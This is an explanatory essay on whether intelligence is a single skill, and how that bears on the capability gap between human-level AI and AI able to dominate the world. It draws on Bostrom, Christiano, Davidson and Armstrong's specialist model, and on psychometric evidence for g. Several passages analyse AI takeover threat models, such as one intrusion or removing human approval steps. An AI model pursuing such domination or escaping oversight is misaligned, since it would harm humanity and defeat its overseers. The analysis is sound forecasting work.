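# Is intelligence a single skill, and how far is human-level AI from AI that could dominate the world?

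## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people at cognitive work, meaning the thinking part of any job, from proving a theorem to negotiating a contract. Forecasters have long argued about when it will arrive. People also disagree about how much more capable an AI would then have to become before it could overpower everyone else, including its makers and their governments. Answers range from a little to an enormous amount. They differ partly because of an older dispute, in both psychology and computer science, over whether intelligence is one skill or many.

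In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compared AI progress to a train and human-level AI to a station, Humanville, which the train will probably pass without slowing down. He placed the stop for superhuman AI "just a short distance farther along the tracks".

The other follows the reasoning of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote a guest note for KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world because a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than everybody else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would bring the team's output to about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world economy.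 He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

How plausible each position seems depends partly on one's theory of intelligence, though neither position is, on its face, such a theory. The short step is much easier to believe on the single-skill view, which holds that one underlying ability largely determines performance on all cognitive tasks, so that improvement in one comes with improvement in the others. On the many-skills view, cognitive abilities are largely separate and an AI must gain them more or less one by one, which makes the distance look longer.

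Few people hold either view in its pure form. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be catastrophic, grant in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that intelligence consists of multiple skills, though with "substantial overlap". On the page *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they describe two siblings, one better at composing music and the other at writing novels, and say nobody can tell which is smarter. But they think it would be silly to refuse the comparison if one sibling were better at one thing and the other at two thousand. From the opposite camp, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that anyone can rank minds on a single line without arbitrary choices, yet they accept that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure. The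 remaining disagreement is about how closely a system's abilities are linked as it improves.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Intelligence is a single skill" can mean at least three things, and people confuse them. It can mean that test-takers who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others. It can mean that one mechanism inside the test-taker produces all of their scores. Or it can mean that improving one ability improves the rest.

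The positive correlation between people's scores on different mental tests is well established. Psychologists call it the positive manifold and summarise it with a general factor, or *g*, the statistical dimension that best captures what the scores share. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests.

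Test scores can yield a general factor even when the tests have no single cause in common. Suppose a large group of people sit three tests, and each test draws on two mental processes: memory and speed for the first, speed and vocabulary for the second, vocabulary and memory for the third. Suppose also that the three processes are independent, so that a person's memory doesn't predict their vocabulary, that they vary equally across people, and that a test score is the sum of its two processes. Any two tests then share one of their two processes, and their scores correlate at 0.5. (The covariance is the variance of the shared process, *v*, and each test has variance 2*v*, so the correlation is *v*/2*v*, or one half.) A statistician who saw only the scores would extract a sizeable general factor, although no process contributes to all three tests.

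If coaching on the first test's question formats raises everyone's score on that test by ten points and leaves their other two scores unchanged, the coaching has not transferred at all. The correlations between the tests also stay the same, because adding the same amount to everyone's score on one test does not affect them.

Real test scores leave the same room for doubt. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) suggests that *g* could be like either the temperature measured by a set of thermometers or an economic index. Thermometer readings agree because a real quantity, temperature, causes all of them. An economic index also condenses many numbers into one, but it does not cause any company to prosper. The paper also describes a network in which separate abilities help one another grow, as language and reasoning do, with no single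 underlying cause. If all the links between abilities are equally strong, this network implies exactly the same covariances between tests as a model with one general factor that affects every test equally, so correlations alone cannot distinguish the two.

Evidence on transfer has to come from training people and seeing what else improves. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related domains (studying algebra to get better at geometry), from far transfer, between loosely related ones (studying algebra to get better at Chinese). In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) pooled results on working-memory exercises, video games, music, chess and exercise games. The far-transfer effect was zero once they corrected for publication bias and compared trainees only with people who did another activity. So humans show a positive manifold, meaning that people who do well on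 one cognitive test tend to do well on others, but no far transfer, at least from programmes like these.

That may not apply to machines, because developers can change them in ways that no training course changes a brain, such as by making them larger. But it does show which of the three claims bears most directly on the size of the step beyond human level. Forecasters need to know whether work that makes a system better at programming, for example, also makes it better at persuasion. Correlated scores across systems can't establish this, because scores would also correlate if better-funded companies built systems that were better at everything by working on each ability separately.

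In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of how that could happen. Alice moves to a new town and memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps even lay out the streets of another town. Some learning, like Beth's, is reusable. They concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of what makes it so, which means the amount of reuse has to be determined by observation.

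### Human level, superintelligence and domination

"Human-level AI" could mean an AI that matches people on average, with its strengths making up for its weaknesses, or one that matches them on every ability. How far human-level AI is from AI that could dominate the world depends on which meaning is used.

Bostrom reports surveys that asked experts about a machine able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A machine could meet that standard and still be very bad at a minority of professions, so the standard is closer to the average reading. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a forecasting study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets a higher standard, which is AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. This standard covers a wider range of work and compares the AI with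 someone better at the job than a typical human.

The average reading depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose an AI is twice as good as a person at programming and half as good at managing people. It scores 1.25 times the human level if the two abilities count equally, but only 0.875 times if management counts three times as much as programming. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula that yields an overall score, there is another, about as plausible, that yields a very different one. They would rather keep a system's capability profile, the whole list of its levels on separate abilities, than reduce it to one score.

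If human-level AI must match people at every ability, there is no need to decide how much each ability counts. But the AI then reaches human level only when its last ability does, and by that point it may be far better than people at nearly everything else. The distance from human level to domination therefore depends on whether human level means matching people on average or at every ability, and a claim about that distance is incomplete unless it specifies which.

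Superintelligence is the usual name for AI beyond human level. Bostrom defines it, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. The definition covers only cognitive performance, not armies, money or control.

Bostrom's other term, decisive strategic advantage, is about power. KatjaGrace defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Whether anyone has such an advantage also depends on everyone else. KatjaGrace points out that the copies of some AI could together be worth more than the rest of humanity's joint efforts without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different people and companies would control different copies. Conversely, an AI that was mediocre at most things might dominate if it was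 far enough ahead in the few abilities that matter in a struggle for power, which Bostrom listed.

People disagree about how large a gain would be enough to dominate the world, and a theory of intelligence would not settle the question. One member of the reading group, diegocaleiro, objected to Christiano's 10,000-fold figure because a project would not have to outproduce the whole economy and might only need to outmatch the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

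The gap is the improvement in capability that separates human-level AI from AI with a decisive strategic advantage. If rival systems and defences improve along with the leading AI, the leader needs a larger improvement to gain that advantage.

The size of the gap depends just as much on how human-level AI is defined. Davidson's forecast ends with AI that can do every cognitive task, running in enough copies to replace all human cognitive output. He thinks that by then there would very likely be AI able to disempower humanity permanently. If human-level AI means the endpoint of his forecast, there is almost no gap. Someone who instead means a single system that matches a typical office worker on average could agree with Davidson about every fact and still call the gap huge.

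Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Davidson uses the word for an earlier stretch, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His takeoff ends about where Bostrom's begins, so his median of three years is not an estimate of how long Bostrom's would take. For Bostrom's stretch, Davidson offered only a brief best guess of less than a year, mainly because he expected human-level AI to multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold.

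### Size, speed and smoothness

The gap between human-level AI and AI that could dominate the world is a difference in capability, which is easy to confuse with the time needed to close it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates the question of how much more capable than humans AI can become from the question of how much time and how many resources that would take.

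Davidson estimates the time a takeoff needs as roughly the distance divided by the average speed. He measures distance in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In 2023, his best guess for the distance from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100% was four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. At half an order of magnitude per year, four orders would take eight years. Over the same distance, his fuller economic model gave about twelve years if AI contributed nothing to AI research, and about five if it took over more and more of that research.

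The time needed to get from human level to domination can be calculated the same way, by dividing the size of the gap by the speed of progress, whatever the units turn out to be. Crossing eight orders of magnitude at four per year takes two years, while crossing one order of magnitude at a quarter of an order per year takes four. A large gap can therefore take less time to cross than a small one, so someone who expects a fast takeoff doesn't necessarily think the gap is small.

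Progress is smooth if capability passes through all the levels in between, and sudden if it skips some. Smoothness is separate from speed, since a smooth climb may take only a month and a jump may follow decades of standstill. KatjaGrace reports that the economist Robin Hanson framed his long debate with Yudkowsky as being about whether single innovations in AI design can have very large effects, which is mostly a question about jumps.

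Power can also shift suddenly while capability rises smoothly, because an AI can dominate only once its advantage passes some threshold. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* that gains in intelligence may not always turn directly into gains in power, because capabilities run into bottlenecks and plateaus.

The size of the gap matters as well as the time people would have to prepare, and one reason is that size affects how much warning they get. With a large gap and smooth progress, the world would have AIs that were clearly better than people but still unable to dominate them. People could watch such systems fail, test ways of controlling them and build defences against the next ones. With a small gap, the first human-level AI would be nearly the last warning, even if progress were slow enough to leave some years to act on it.

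The size of the gap also affects whether one developer, or one system, could pull ahead of all the others. According to KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom, the leader in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A developer with a six-month lead would cross a three-month gap before any rival had started. If the gap took ten years to cross, rivals would be crossing it too for nearly all of that time, and could copy, buy or steal what the leader had found. Even then, a short lead can be enough if progress speeds up towards the end, because a project that started only slightly later may still be far behind when the leader finishes.

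## How does the answer change the size of the gap?

The single-skill and many-skills views imply different distances between human-level AI and AI that could dominate the world, and a small example shows why. Suppose that cognitive work draws on four abilities, that human experts score 100 on each, and that an AI can dominate once it scores 150 on every ability that domination requires. These numbers are made up for illustration and are not estimates of how capable any real system is or would have to be.

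On the single-skill view, one underlying ability sets all four of the AI's scores, so in this example they are always equal. An AI at human level scores 100 on every ability and needs 50 more points on each. This 50-point gap is the same whether human level means matching people on average or at every ability, because the AI does both at the same moment. It is also the same however many of the four abilities domination requires.

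In the next case, the AI's profile is uneven. Three of its abilities stand 120, 80 and 40 points above its weakest one. All four rise at the same rate, so these differences stay fixed.

If human level means an average score of 100, an AI with scores of 160, 120, 80 and 40 has reached it. If domination requires a score of 150 in only the two strongest abilities, the second has to rise from 120, a gap of 30. If it requires an average of 150, so that strengths can make up for weaknesses, the gap is 50. If it requires 150 in all four abilities, the weakest has to rise from 40, a gap of 110.

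If human level means that even the weakest ability has reached 100, the AI reaches human level when its scores are 220, 180, 140 and 100. Its second-strongest ability is then already 30 points past the threshold of 150, and its average is 10 points past it. Only the requirement of 150 on all four abilities is still unmet, because the weakest ability is 50 points short.

| What domination requires | Gap if one skill sets all scores | Gap for the uneven AI, if human level means an average of 100 | Gap for the uneven AI, if human level means the weakest ability is at 100 |
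|---|---|---|---|
| The two strongest abilities at 150 | 50 | 30 | −30 |
| An average of 150 | 50 | 50 | −10 |
| All four abilities at 150 | 50 | 110 | 50 |

A negative gap means the AI became able to dominate before it met the definition of human level. In the top right-hand case, the AI's second-strongest ability passed 150 when its weakest was still at 70. Someone who planned to start worrying once AI matched people at everything would have started after it could already dominate.

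Separate skills can therefore shrink, reverse or enlarge the gap, depending on how people define human level and whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. The uneven AI is halfway between the two views because its abilities are at different levels, as on the many-skills view, but still improve in step, as on the single-skill view. Unevenness alone is enough to produce every number in the last two columns.

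The gap also depends on which abilities domination requires, not just how many. If domination required only the AI's weakest ability, the gap would be 110 on the average reading, the same as if it required all four.

The size of the gap depends less on these definitions when the AI's abilities are more even. If the differences were half as large (60, 40, 20 and 0), the gaps would be 40, 50 and 80 on the average reading and 10, 20 and 50 on the strict one, none of them negative. The pattern also holds if the scores grow by equal percentages rather than equal numbers of points. An AI at 160, 120, 80 and 40 would then have to multiply its scores by 1.25 to get its two strongest abilities to the threshold, by 1.5 to average 150, and by 3.75 to get all four to the threshold. If intelligence were a single skill, the multiplier would be 1.5.

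Many forecasts of human-level AI use the strict definition. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies AI forecasting, gives the definition from two expert surveys, in 2016 and 2022, as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasts of when such machines will arrive therefore apply to the last column of the table. AI Impacts warns that predictions about such machines may come true before any machine meets the definition, but it finds the looser definition, a machine that is competitive overall, hard to make meaningful. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, so a microscope might count as superhuman under the looser definition.

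### Substitutes and bottlenecks

The rows of the table differ in how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Requiring an average of 150 treats all four abilities as substitutable, because a high score on one offsets a low score on another. Requiring 150 on each makes the weakest ability a bottleneck, because it limits the whole result however strong the others are.

There are many possibilities in between, which Fourati (2025) arranges in a family of averages in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The ordinary average lets strengths fully offset weaknesses. The geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, lets them do so less, and the harmonic mean less still. The minimum, at the far end, counts only the lowest score. The AI with scores of 160, 120, 80 and 40 gets 100 by the ordinary average, about 89 by the geometric mean, about 77 by the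 harmonic mean and 40 by the minimum.

Fourati thinks the stricter rules measure general intelligence better, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. He calculates that a published profile of OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 58% of human level on the ordinary average but only 24% on his measure, which averages the scores from the range of rules between the ordinary and harmonic averages.

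The same rules can describe what domination requires. If the AI again starts with scores of 160, 120, 80 and 40, and all four rise together, each score must rise by 50 points for the ordinary average to reach 150, about 57 for the geometric mean, about 63 for the harmonic mean, and 110 for the minimum. A moderate bottleneck therefore adds little to the gap in this example, because fixed differences between scores matter less as all the scores rise. Only a strict bottleneck, where strength elsewhere does not help at all, more than doubles the gap. People who expect a large gap because "everything has bottlenecks" would have to assume either strict bottlenecks or a far more uneven profile.

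Some economists think that production comes close to that. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy as many tasks, all of them "weak links". Even if output on every task but one were infinite, total output would be no higher than the output of the remaining task. When Jones and Tonetti simulated a future in which automation continues along its broad historical pattern, annual growth reached only 2.5% by 2075. When they let the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth did explode, but not until around 2060, once machines had taken over the last weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s. Its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

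Seizing power may not work like production, though. Jones adds that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may speed up its dangers, because damaging one link can do great harm. With an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering, a malicious person could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An attacker needs one strong ability and one weak point, which is closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one. But dominating the world also means keeping control, which could require the other abilities too.

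The unevenness of AI's abilities relative to people's is commonly called jaggedness. The essay *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) offers a rule of thumb for telling the cases apart. Coey writes that an AI's best performance matters most where a single success is enough, as in the search for a proof that anyone can easily check, and its worst performance matters most where a single failure can be catastrophic. An AI that tried to take over might face both conditions, since it could gain access through one brilliant intrusion but be exposed by one clumsy message.

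### When abilities do not rise together

So far the four scores have moved together. On the many-skills view, they can move separately, and then each skill has its own gap. For the AI with scores of 160, 120, 80 and 40, the gaps are 0, 30, 70 and 110.

Suppose that raising one ability by one point takes one unit of work. Bringing all four abilities to 150 then takes 210 units, whereas on the single-skill view 50 units would raise them all at once. This is the large gap that sceptics have in mind. But if domination needs only the AI's two strongest abilities, developers need 30 units, which is less than the single-skill view would require. Having to improve each ability separately therefore widens the gap only if domination requires many abilities, or ones at which the AI is bad.

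An ability can also stop improving. *The Shape of AI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, gives the example of memory, since language models do not permanently learn new tasks as they work. If that proves harder to fix than researchers expect, AI could stay far below people in some areas while being superhuman in others. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, likewise expects AI's abilities to remain extremely uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the stronger prediction that AI will never pass through a phase of being humanlike overall. If the weakest ability in the earlier example stays at 40, the two strongest could still pass 150, but the AI would never reach human level in the strict sense, so there would be no starting point for measuring the distance from human level to domination.

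AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes one argument for a sudden jump if the weak ability eventually catches up. To replace a person at a task, a machine needs some minimum of every ability the task involves. By the time the last ability reaches its minimum, the others may be far beyond theirs. For example, self-driving cars might be much better than people at noticing bicycles long before they are safe enough to drive in all conditions. When they do take over the roads, cycling could suddenly become much safer. By the same reasoning, the first AI able to replace people at every task could bring such jumps in several fields at once.

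AI Impacts is unconvinced by this argument because one kind of process often replaces another, yet large jumps in technology are rare. It had verified only about five that were worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The argument also depends on the machine replacing the person all at once, but people usually use the machine for what it does well and do the rest themselves. For example, drivers have long used computers to navigate, so driverless cars won't bring a jump in how well cars navigate.

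In the simple model of this division of labour in Coey's essay, output is the product of the skill applied to each task, and each task can go to whichever is better at it, the person or the AI. The uneven AI scores 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 times the expert level on the four tasks. Working alone, it produces 1.6 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.61 times what the experts produce. If experts take over the two tasks at which it is worse, the team produces 1.6 × 1.2 × 1 × 1, or 1.92 times what the experts produce alone.

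This works only if the tasks can be separated. Coey notes that some jobs are too messy to split, so either a person or the AI has to do the whole bundle. Suppose that in the example the first task can't be separated from the fourth, or the second from the third. The AI manages 0.64 on one bundle and 0.96 on the other. People do better on both, and the AI's great strength at the first task is of no use until it overcomes its weakness at the fourth.

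AI Impacts concedes a related limit. If a computer is very fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't combine its speed with their own steering. Speed of thought is therefore more likely than knowledge or navigation to give AI a sudden advantage. People become more capable when they look up what an AI knows and act on it, but they can't borrow its speed in the same way. An AI that needed a person's approval at every step would work at the person's speed, and it would gain its full speed advantage at once if that approval were no longer needed.

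### A specialist that could win

In a post on the forum LessWrong, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong proposed a toy model of how an AI could dominate while most of its abilities were poor. In the model, an AI has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. Multiplication seems to favour generalists, because a zero in any score makes power zero, and adding a point to a low score raises power by a larger percentage than adding a point to a high one.

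Armstrong then compared three hypothetical designs that take the same effort to build. The first scores (10, 10, 10), for a power of 1,000. The second scores (20, 20, 5), for a power of 2,000, and the third scores (100, 5, 5), for a power of 2,500. The most lopsided design is therefore the most powerful, even under a rule that penalises lopsidedness.

Armstrong also had to assume that specialists can't easily combine their strengths. If a (100, 5, 5) system and a (5, 100, 5) system could combine perfectly, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. He assumed that merging them in one brain yields only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. He tentatively concluded that the most dangerous AI might have "a bare minimum" of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow kind.

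The result comes from the model's assumption about effort, not from its rule for power. If effort were the sum of the scores, the (100, 5, 5) design would take 110 points, and the same 110 points spread evenly would produce a generalist with a power of about 49,000, roughly twenty times as much. Armstrong offered two reasons why a specialist might take less effort to build. High social intelligence could depend on a delicate balance that adding spatial ability would upset, or an AI might find it easier to improve itself within a narrow domain. He claimed only that this was possible. Still, the model is useful because it separates the claim that broad ability is more powerful from the claim that it is the quickest way to power, which people tend to confuse.

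In a comment on the post, Wei Dai observed that a narrow AI with no general intelligence becomes an AI of Armstrong's dangerous type as soon as a person uses it, because the person supplies the minimum general intelligence it lacks. People can make up for an AI's weaknesses in a bid for power just as they can in a job. The gap might then be quite small for a team of people and machines, but the AI's own weaknesses would still affect whether it could later do without the people.

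### Is dimensionality beside the point?

The best-known objection to treating intelligence as one quantity comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote differential equations for the growth of intelligence, which only make sense if intelligence is a number. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but argued that the conclusions depend on it. He thought the case for a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence was significantly weaker without it. Bostrom had stressed that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is small compared with the difference between a person and a mouse. Davis agreed, but denied that AI must therefore cross the smaller distance faster, because whatever made Einstein exceptional is rarer than what all people share,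 and researchers therefore know less about it.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, says the argument doesn't depend on intelligence being one-dimensional. Bostrom had already remarked that one could represent a mind by a profile of abilities. MIRI also quotes a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that never mentions intelligence. In his version, systems good at programming build systems that are better at it, which build better ones still, and various reasoning abilities improve as programming does.

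That version drops the single number but still assumes that abilities are linked, which the many-skills view disputes. MIRI acknowledges the issue when it lists, among the questions that matter, whether other abilities would come along or "lag far behind". Suppose that the strongest ability in the four-ability example rises from 160 to 1,000 while the others stay at 120, 80 and 40. The average is now 310, more than twice the threshold, but the AI still fails the test of having two abilities at 150 and is no closer to having four. So the objection that abilities may not rise together matters more than the objection to a single scale, and it is the stronger reading of Davis's case.

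Yudkowsky and Soares, who cite Davis in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reply that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans vastly outclass chimpanzees. They say a similar gap "could still open up" between AI and people.

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) use the comparison with size to make the same point as a joke. Their April Fools' paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, "proves" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. They argue that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because nobody has said whether it refers to height, weight, volume or some other measure, and any future machine will surely be larger than people by some measures and smaller by others. They also argue that a machine and a human together will always be larger than the machine alone. Both arguments have well-known counterparts about intelligence,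 and both would rule out machines that already exist, such as cranes.

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a 2025 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, argues that the number of dimensions hardly matters. Chimpanzees may beat people at a few tasks, but at some point that stopped mattering, and chimpanzees now survive because humans let them.

The reply is right that one kind of mind can overpower another without ranking above it on a single scale or beating it at everything. It is therefore a mistake to argue that AI can't dominate because intelligence has many dimensions. But Davis made a narrower argument. He doubted that the step from human to superhuman would be quick, and the reply doesn't address how big an improvement would open the gap. The chimpanzee case compares a species that dominates with one that doesn't, but it gives no measure of the distance between them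 that anyone could apply to machines. It is therefore as consistent with a gap of 30 as with a gap of 110.

Comparing intelligence with size also assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether intelligence is a single skill. Geometry ties a body's measures together, so a statue twice as tall as another of the same shape and material has eight times the volume and weight. That is why people can talk about larger machines without choosing a measure. If cognitive abilities are tied together as tightly, talking about intelligence this way is harmless. Otherwise, an AI may surpass humans in only a narrow range of abilities, like the lamp post that Garfinkel and colleagues mention in a footnote, which exceeds human size only in a narrow dimension.

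AGI Friday deals with uneven abilities by proposing that artificial general intelligence has arrived when nobody can find a way in which AI is still less capable than people. This standard is clear, but it is also the strict one in the last column of the table, under which an AI may be able to dominate the world before it qualifies. Coey makes the same point about strict standards in general. When abilities are very uneven, an AI's worst performance is a lagging indicator, so judging AI by it is less cautious than it sounds.

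Kenny Easwaran, who helped work out the argument in AGI Friday, disagreed on one point. He expects AI systems, however skilled, to keep doing some things that look incredibly stupid and harm their own aims. They might learn to work around their weaknesses, much as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system attempting something really big would run into some of them anyway. He still saw a danger, but thought a catastrophe would look stranger than most depictions, in which the AI smoothly solves every problem. In the example's terms, he expects a large project to hit bottlenecks that a small one could avoid. World domination is an extremely large project, so his point, if correct, favours the lower rows of the table.

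Davis also objected that more intelligence need not bring correspondingly more power, even if intelligence were a single number. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to relate to people as people do to mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant to a mouse, since an elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not dominate mice. He also said that running a machine faster only saves time, because a slower machine can do the same work given more time.

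MIRI replied that such a machine would be dangerous precisely because it saves time. Bostrom had estimated that it is physically possible to think at least a million times faster than a human brain. At that rate, an AI could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years of it in a day. MIRI allows that some discoveries might first require a new particle accelerator, which the AI would have to wait for people to build. The estimate is a good answer to the point about the elephant, since it describes an advantage much greater than any that one mammal has over another. But it is an estimate of how far AI could surpass human level, not of how far it would have to do so before it could dominate the world. A hundredfold speed-up might be ample, or it might be useless without better judgement.

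The step could be small if power depends on thresholds. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve gradually for years until one can reach the next island. It doubts that such thresholds usually produce sudden jumps in value, because people spend more to reach a threshold when they expect a large reward. If guns became a hundred times more useful at a muzzle speed of 500 metres per second, manufacturers would put effort into a 500-metre gun until it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce, and buyers would pay much more for it. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument with uncertain support. The argument also works only if people know roughly where the threshold lies, as gunmakers might, and nobody knows that about world domination.

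## Is human intelligence a single skill?

For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, mostly by giving many people several tests and comparing the scores. The English psychologist Charles Spearman started this research in 1904 with *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He wanted to know whether children who did well at school were also better at telling apart nearly identical sensations, such as two notes of almost the same pitch.

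### From school marks to a general factor

Spearman's best-known figures came from 22 boys at a preparatory school who were all taking music lessons. He had their exam results in four subjects, a ranking of their musical ability and their scores on a pitch test. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank people in exactly the same order, and 0 means that the measures are unrelated.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
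|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, and music correlated more strongly with classics than with pitch. The correlations also shrink steadily towards the bottom and right of the table, a pattern Spearman called a hierarchy. One common ability would produce such a pattern. If each measure reflects that ability to a different degree and the measures share nothing else, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with the common ability. Dividing a third measure's correlation with classics by its correlation with French should then give the same ratio whichever measure is used. The ratios are roughly constant, at 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for pitch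 and 1.11 for music.

Spearman also argued that measurement errors make correlations look weaker than they are, and he demonstrated his correction with a shooting target. A man and a woman each fired several rounds at the same series of numbered bands. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives a corrected correlation of about 1, which is right because both were aiming at the same bands.

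He then did the same with children at a village school. Ratings of their intelligence correlated with one another at 0.55, tests of their hearing, sight and touch correlated with one another at 0.25, and the ratings correlated with the tests at 0.38. The corrected correlation between the ratings and the tests was again about 1. Spearman concluded that what the ratings had in common was also what the sensory tests had in common, and that all branches of intellectual activity draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open, with the words in brackets, whether there was one cause or several.

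Even in his own data, the common function did not account for everything. After correction, what two Latin exercises had in common correlated at only 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common, so each language also involved something of its own.

Spearman's estimates were much less certain than he thought. With 22 pupils, an observed correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. For the preparatory school, he also had to guess how reliable his pitch test was, which affected the size of his correction. But his basic finding has held up despite this weak evidence. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, collected 97 sets of test scores from 52,340 people. A single factor emerged immediately in 71 of the sets. In 23 of the other 26, several factors emerged that were correlated enough to yield a single higher-level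 factor. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, cautioned that finding a general factor in every dataset doesn't prove that it is the same factor each time.

### What "half the variance" means

The first factor in Warne and Burningham's samples explained 45.9% of the variance on average. Variance measures how much people's scores differ. To see what such a figure means, suppose there are four tests, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at one third.

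| | A | B | C | D | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 2 |
| B | ⅓ | 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 2 |
| C | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 | ⅓ | 2 |
| D | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 | 2 |

If we add up each person's four scores, the variance of the sums is the total of all sixteen entries in the table, which is 8. Each test's row total, 2, is its covariance with the sum. Dividing it by the square root of 8 gives the correlation between the test and the sum, about 0.71. The square of this correlation is 0.5, so the sum accounts for half of the variance in each test. The other half consists of differences among people with the same sum, such as one who is better at A and another who is better at D.

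Because the four tests in this example are interchangeable, their plain sum is also the first principal component, the weighted sum that accounts for the most variance. Spearman's correlations are uneven, so his six measures get different weights, and the first component explains about 68% of the variance.

The figure of one half overstates how much the tests have in common. Even if the four tests were completely unrelated, their sum would account for a quarter of the variance, because each test is part of the sum. Stricter methods count only the variance the tests share, and by those methods the general factor in the example explains one third of the total.

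Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which the general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. The general factor is therefore not just a product of one psychologist's choice of tests, although all of these sets consist of tasks that psychologists regard as mental tests.

The rest of the variance also has a structure. The psychologist John Carroll, who surveyed the field in 1993, described three levels of ability. Narrow abilities are at the bottom, and above them are broad ones such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* explains that these broad abilities still correlate with one another, which is why *g*, the general factor, is at the top. People differ in their overall level and,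 by about as much, in what they are good at, so Carroll's hierarchy fits neither the view that intelligence is a single skill nor the view that it is a set of unrelated skills.

### Why do the scores correlate?

The simplest explanation is a common cause, a property of the brain that affects performance on every test. Spearman later called it mental energy. Others have proposed the speed or efficiency of nerve cells, or a network that links the frontal and parietal regions of the brain. Van der Maas and colleagues object that a century of research has not produced a consensus on what the cause is.

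In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed a sampling theory. It works like the earlier example of three tests overlapping in memory, speed and vocabulary, but with a great many small processes in place of those three. Suppose a mind contains 10,000 independent processes, people vary equally on all of them, and a test score is the sum of the processes the test uses. If each of ten tests uses 3,600 processes picked at random, any two tests will share about 36% of their processes, or 1,296. The correlation between the two tests is the number of processes they share divided by the number each uses, 1,296/3,600, or 0.36.

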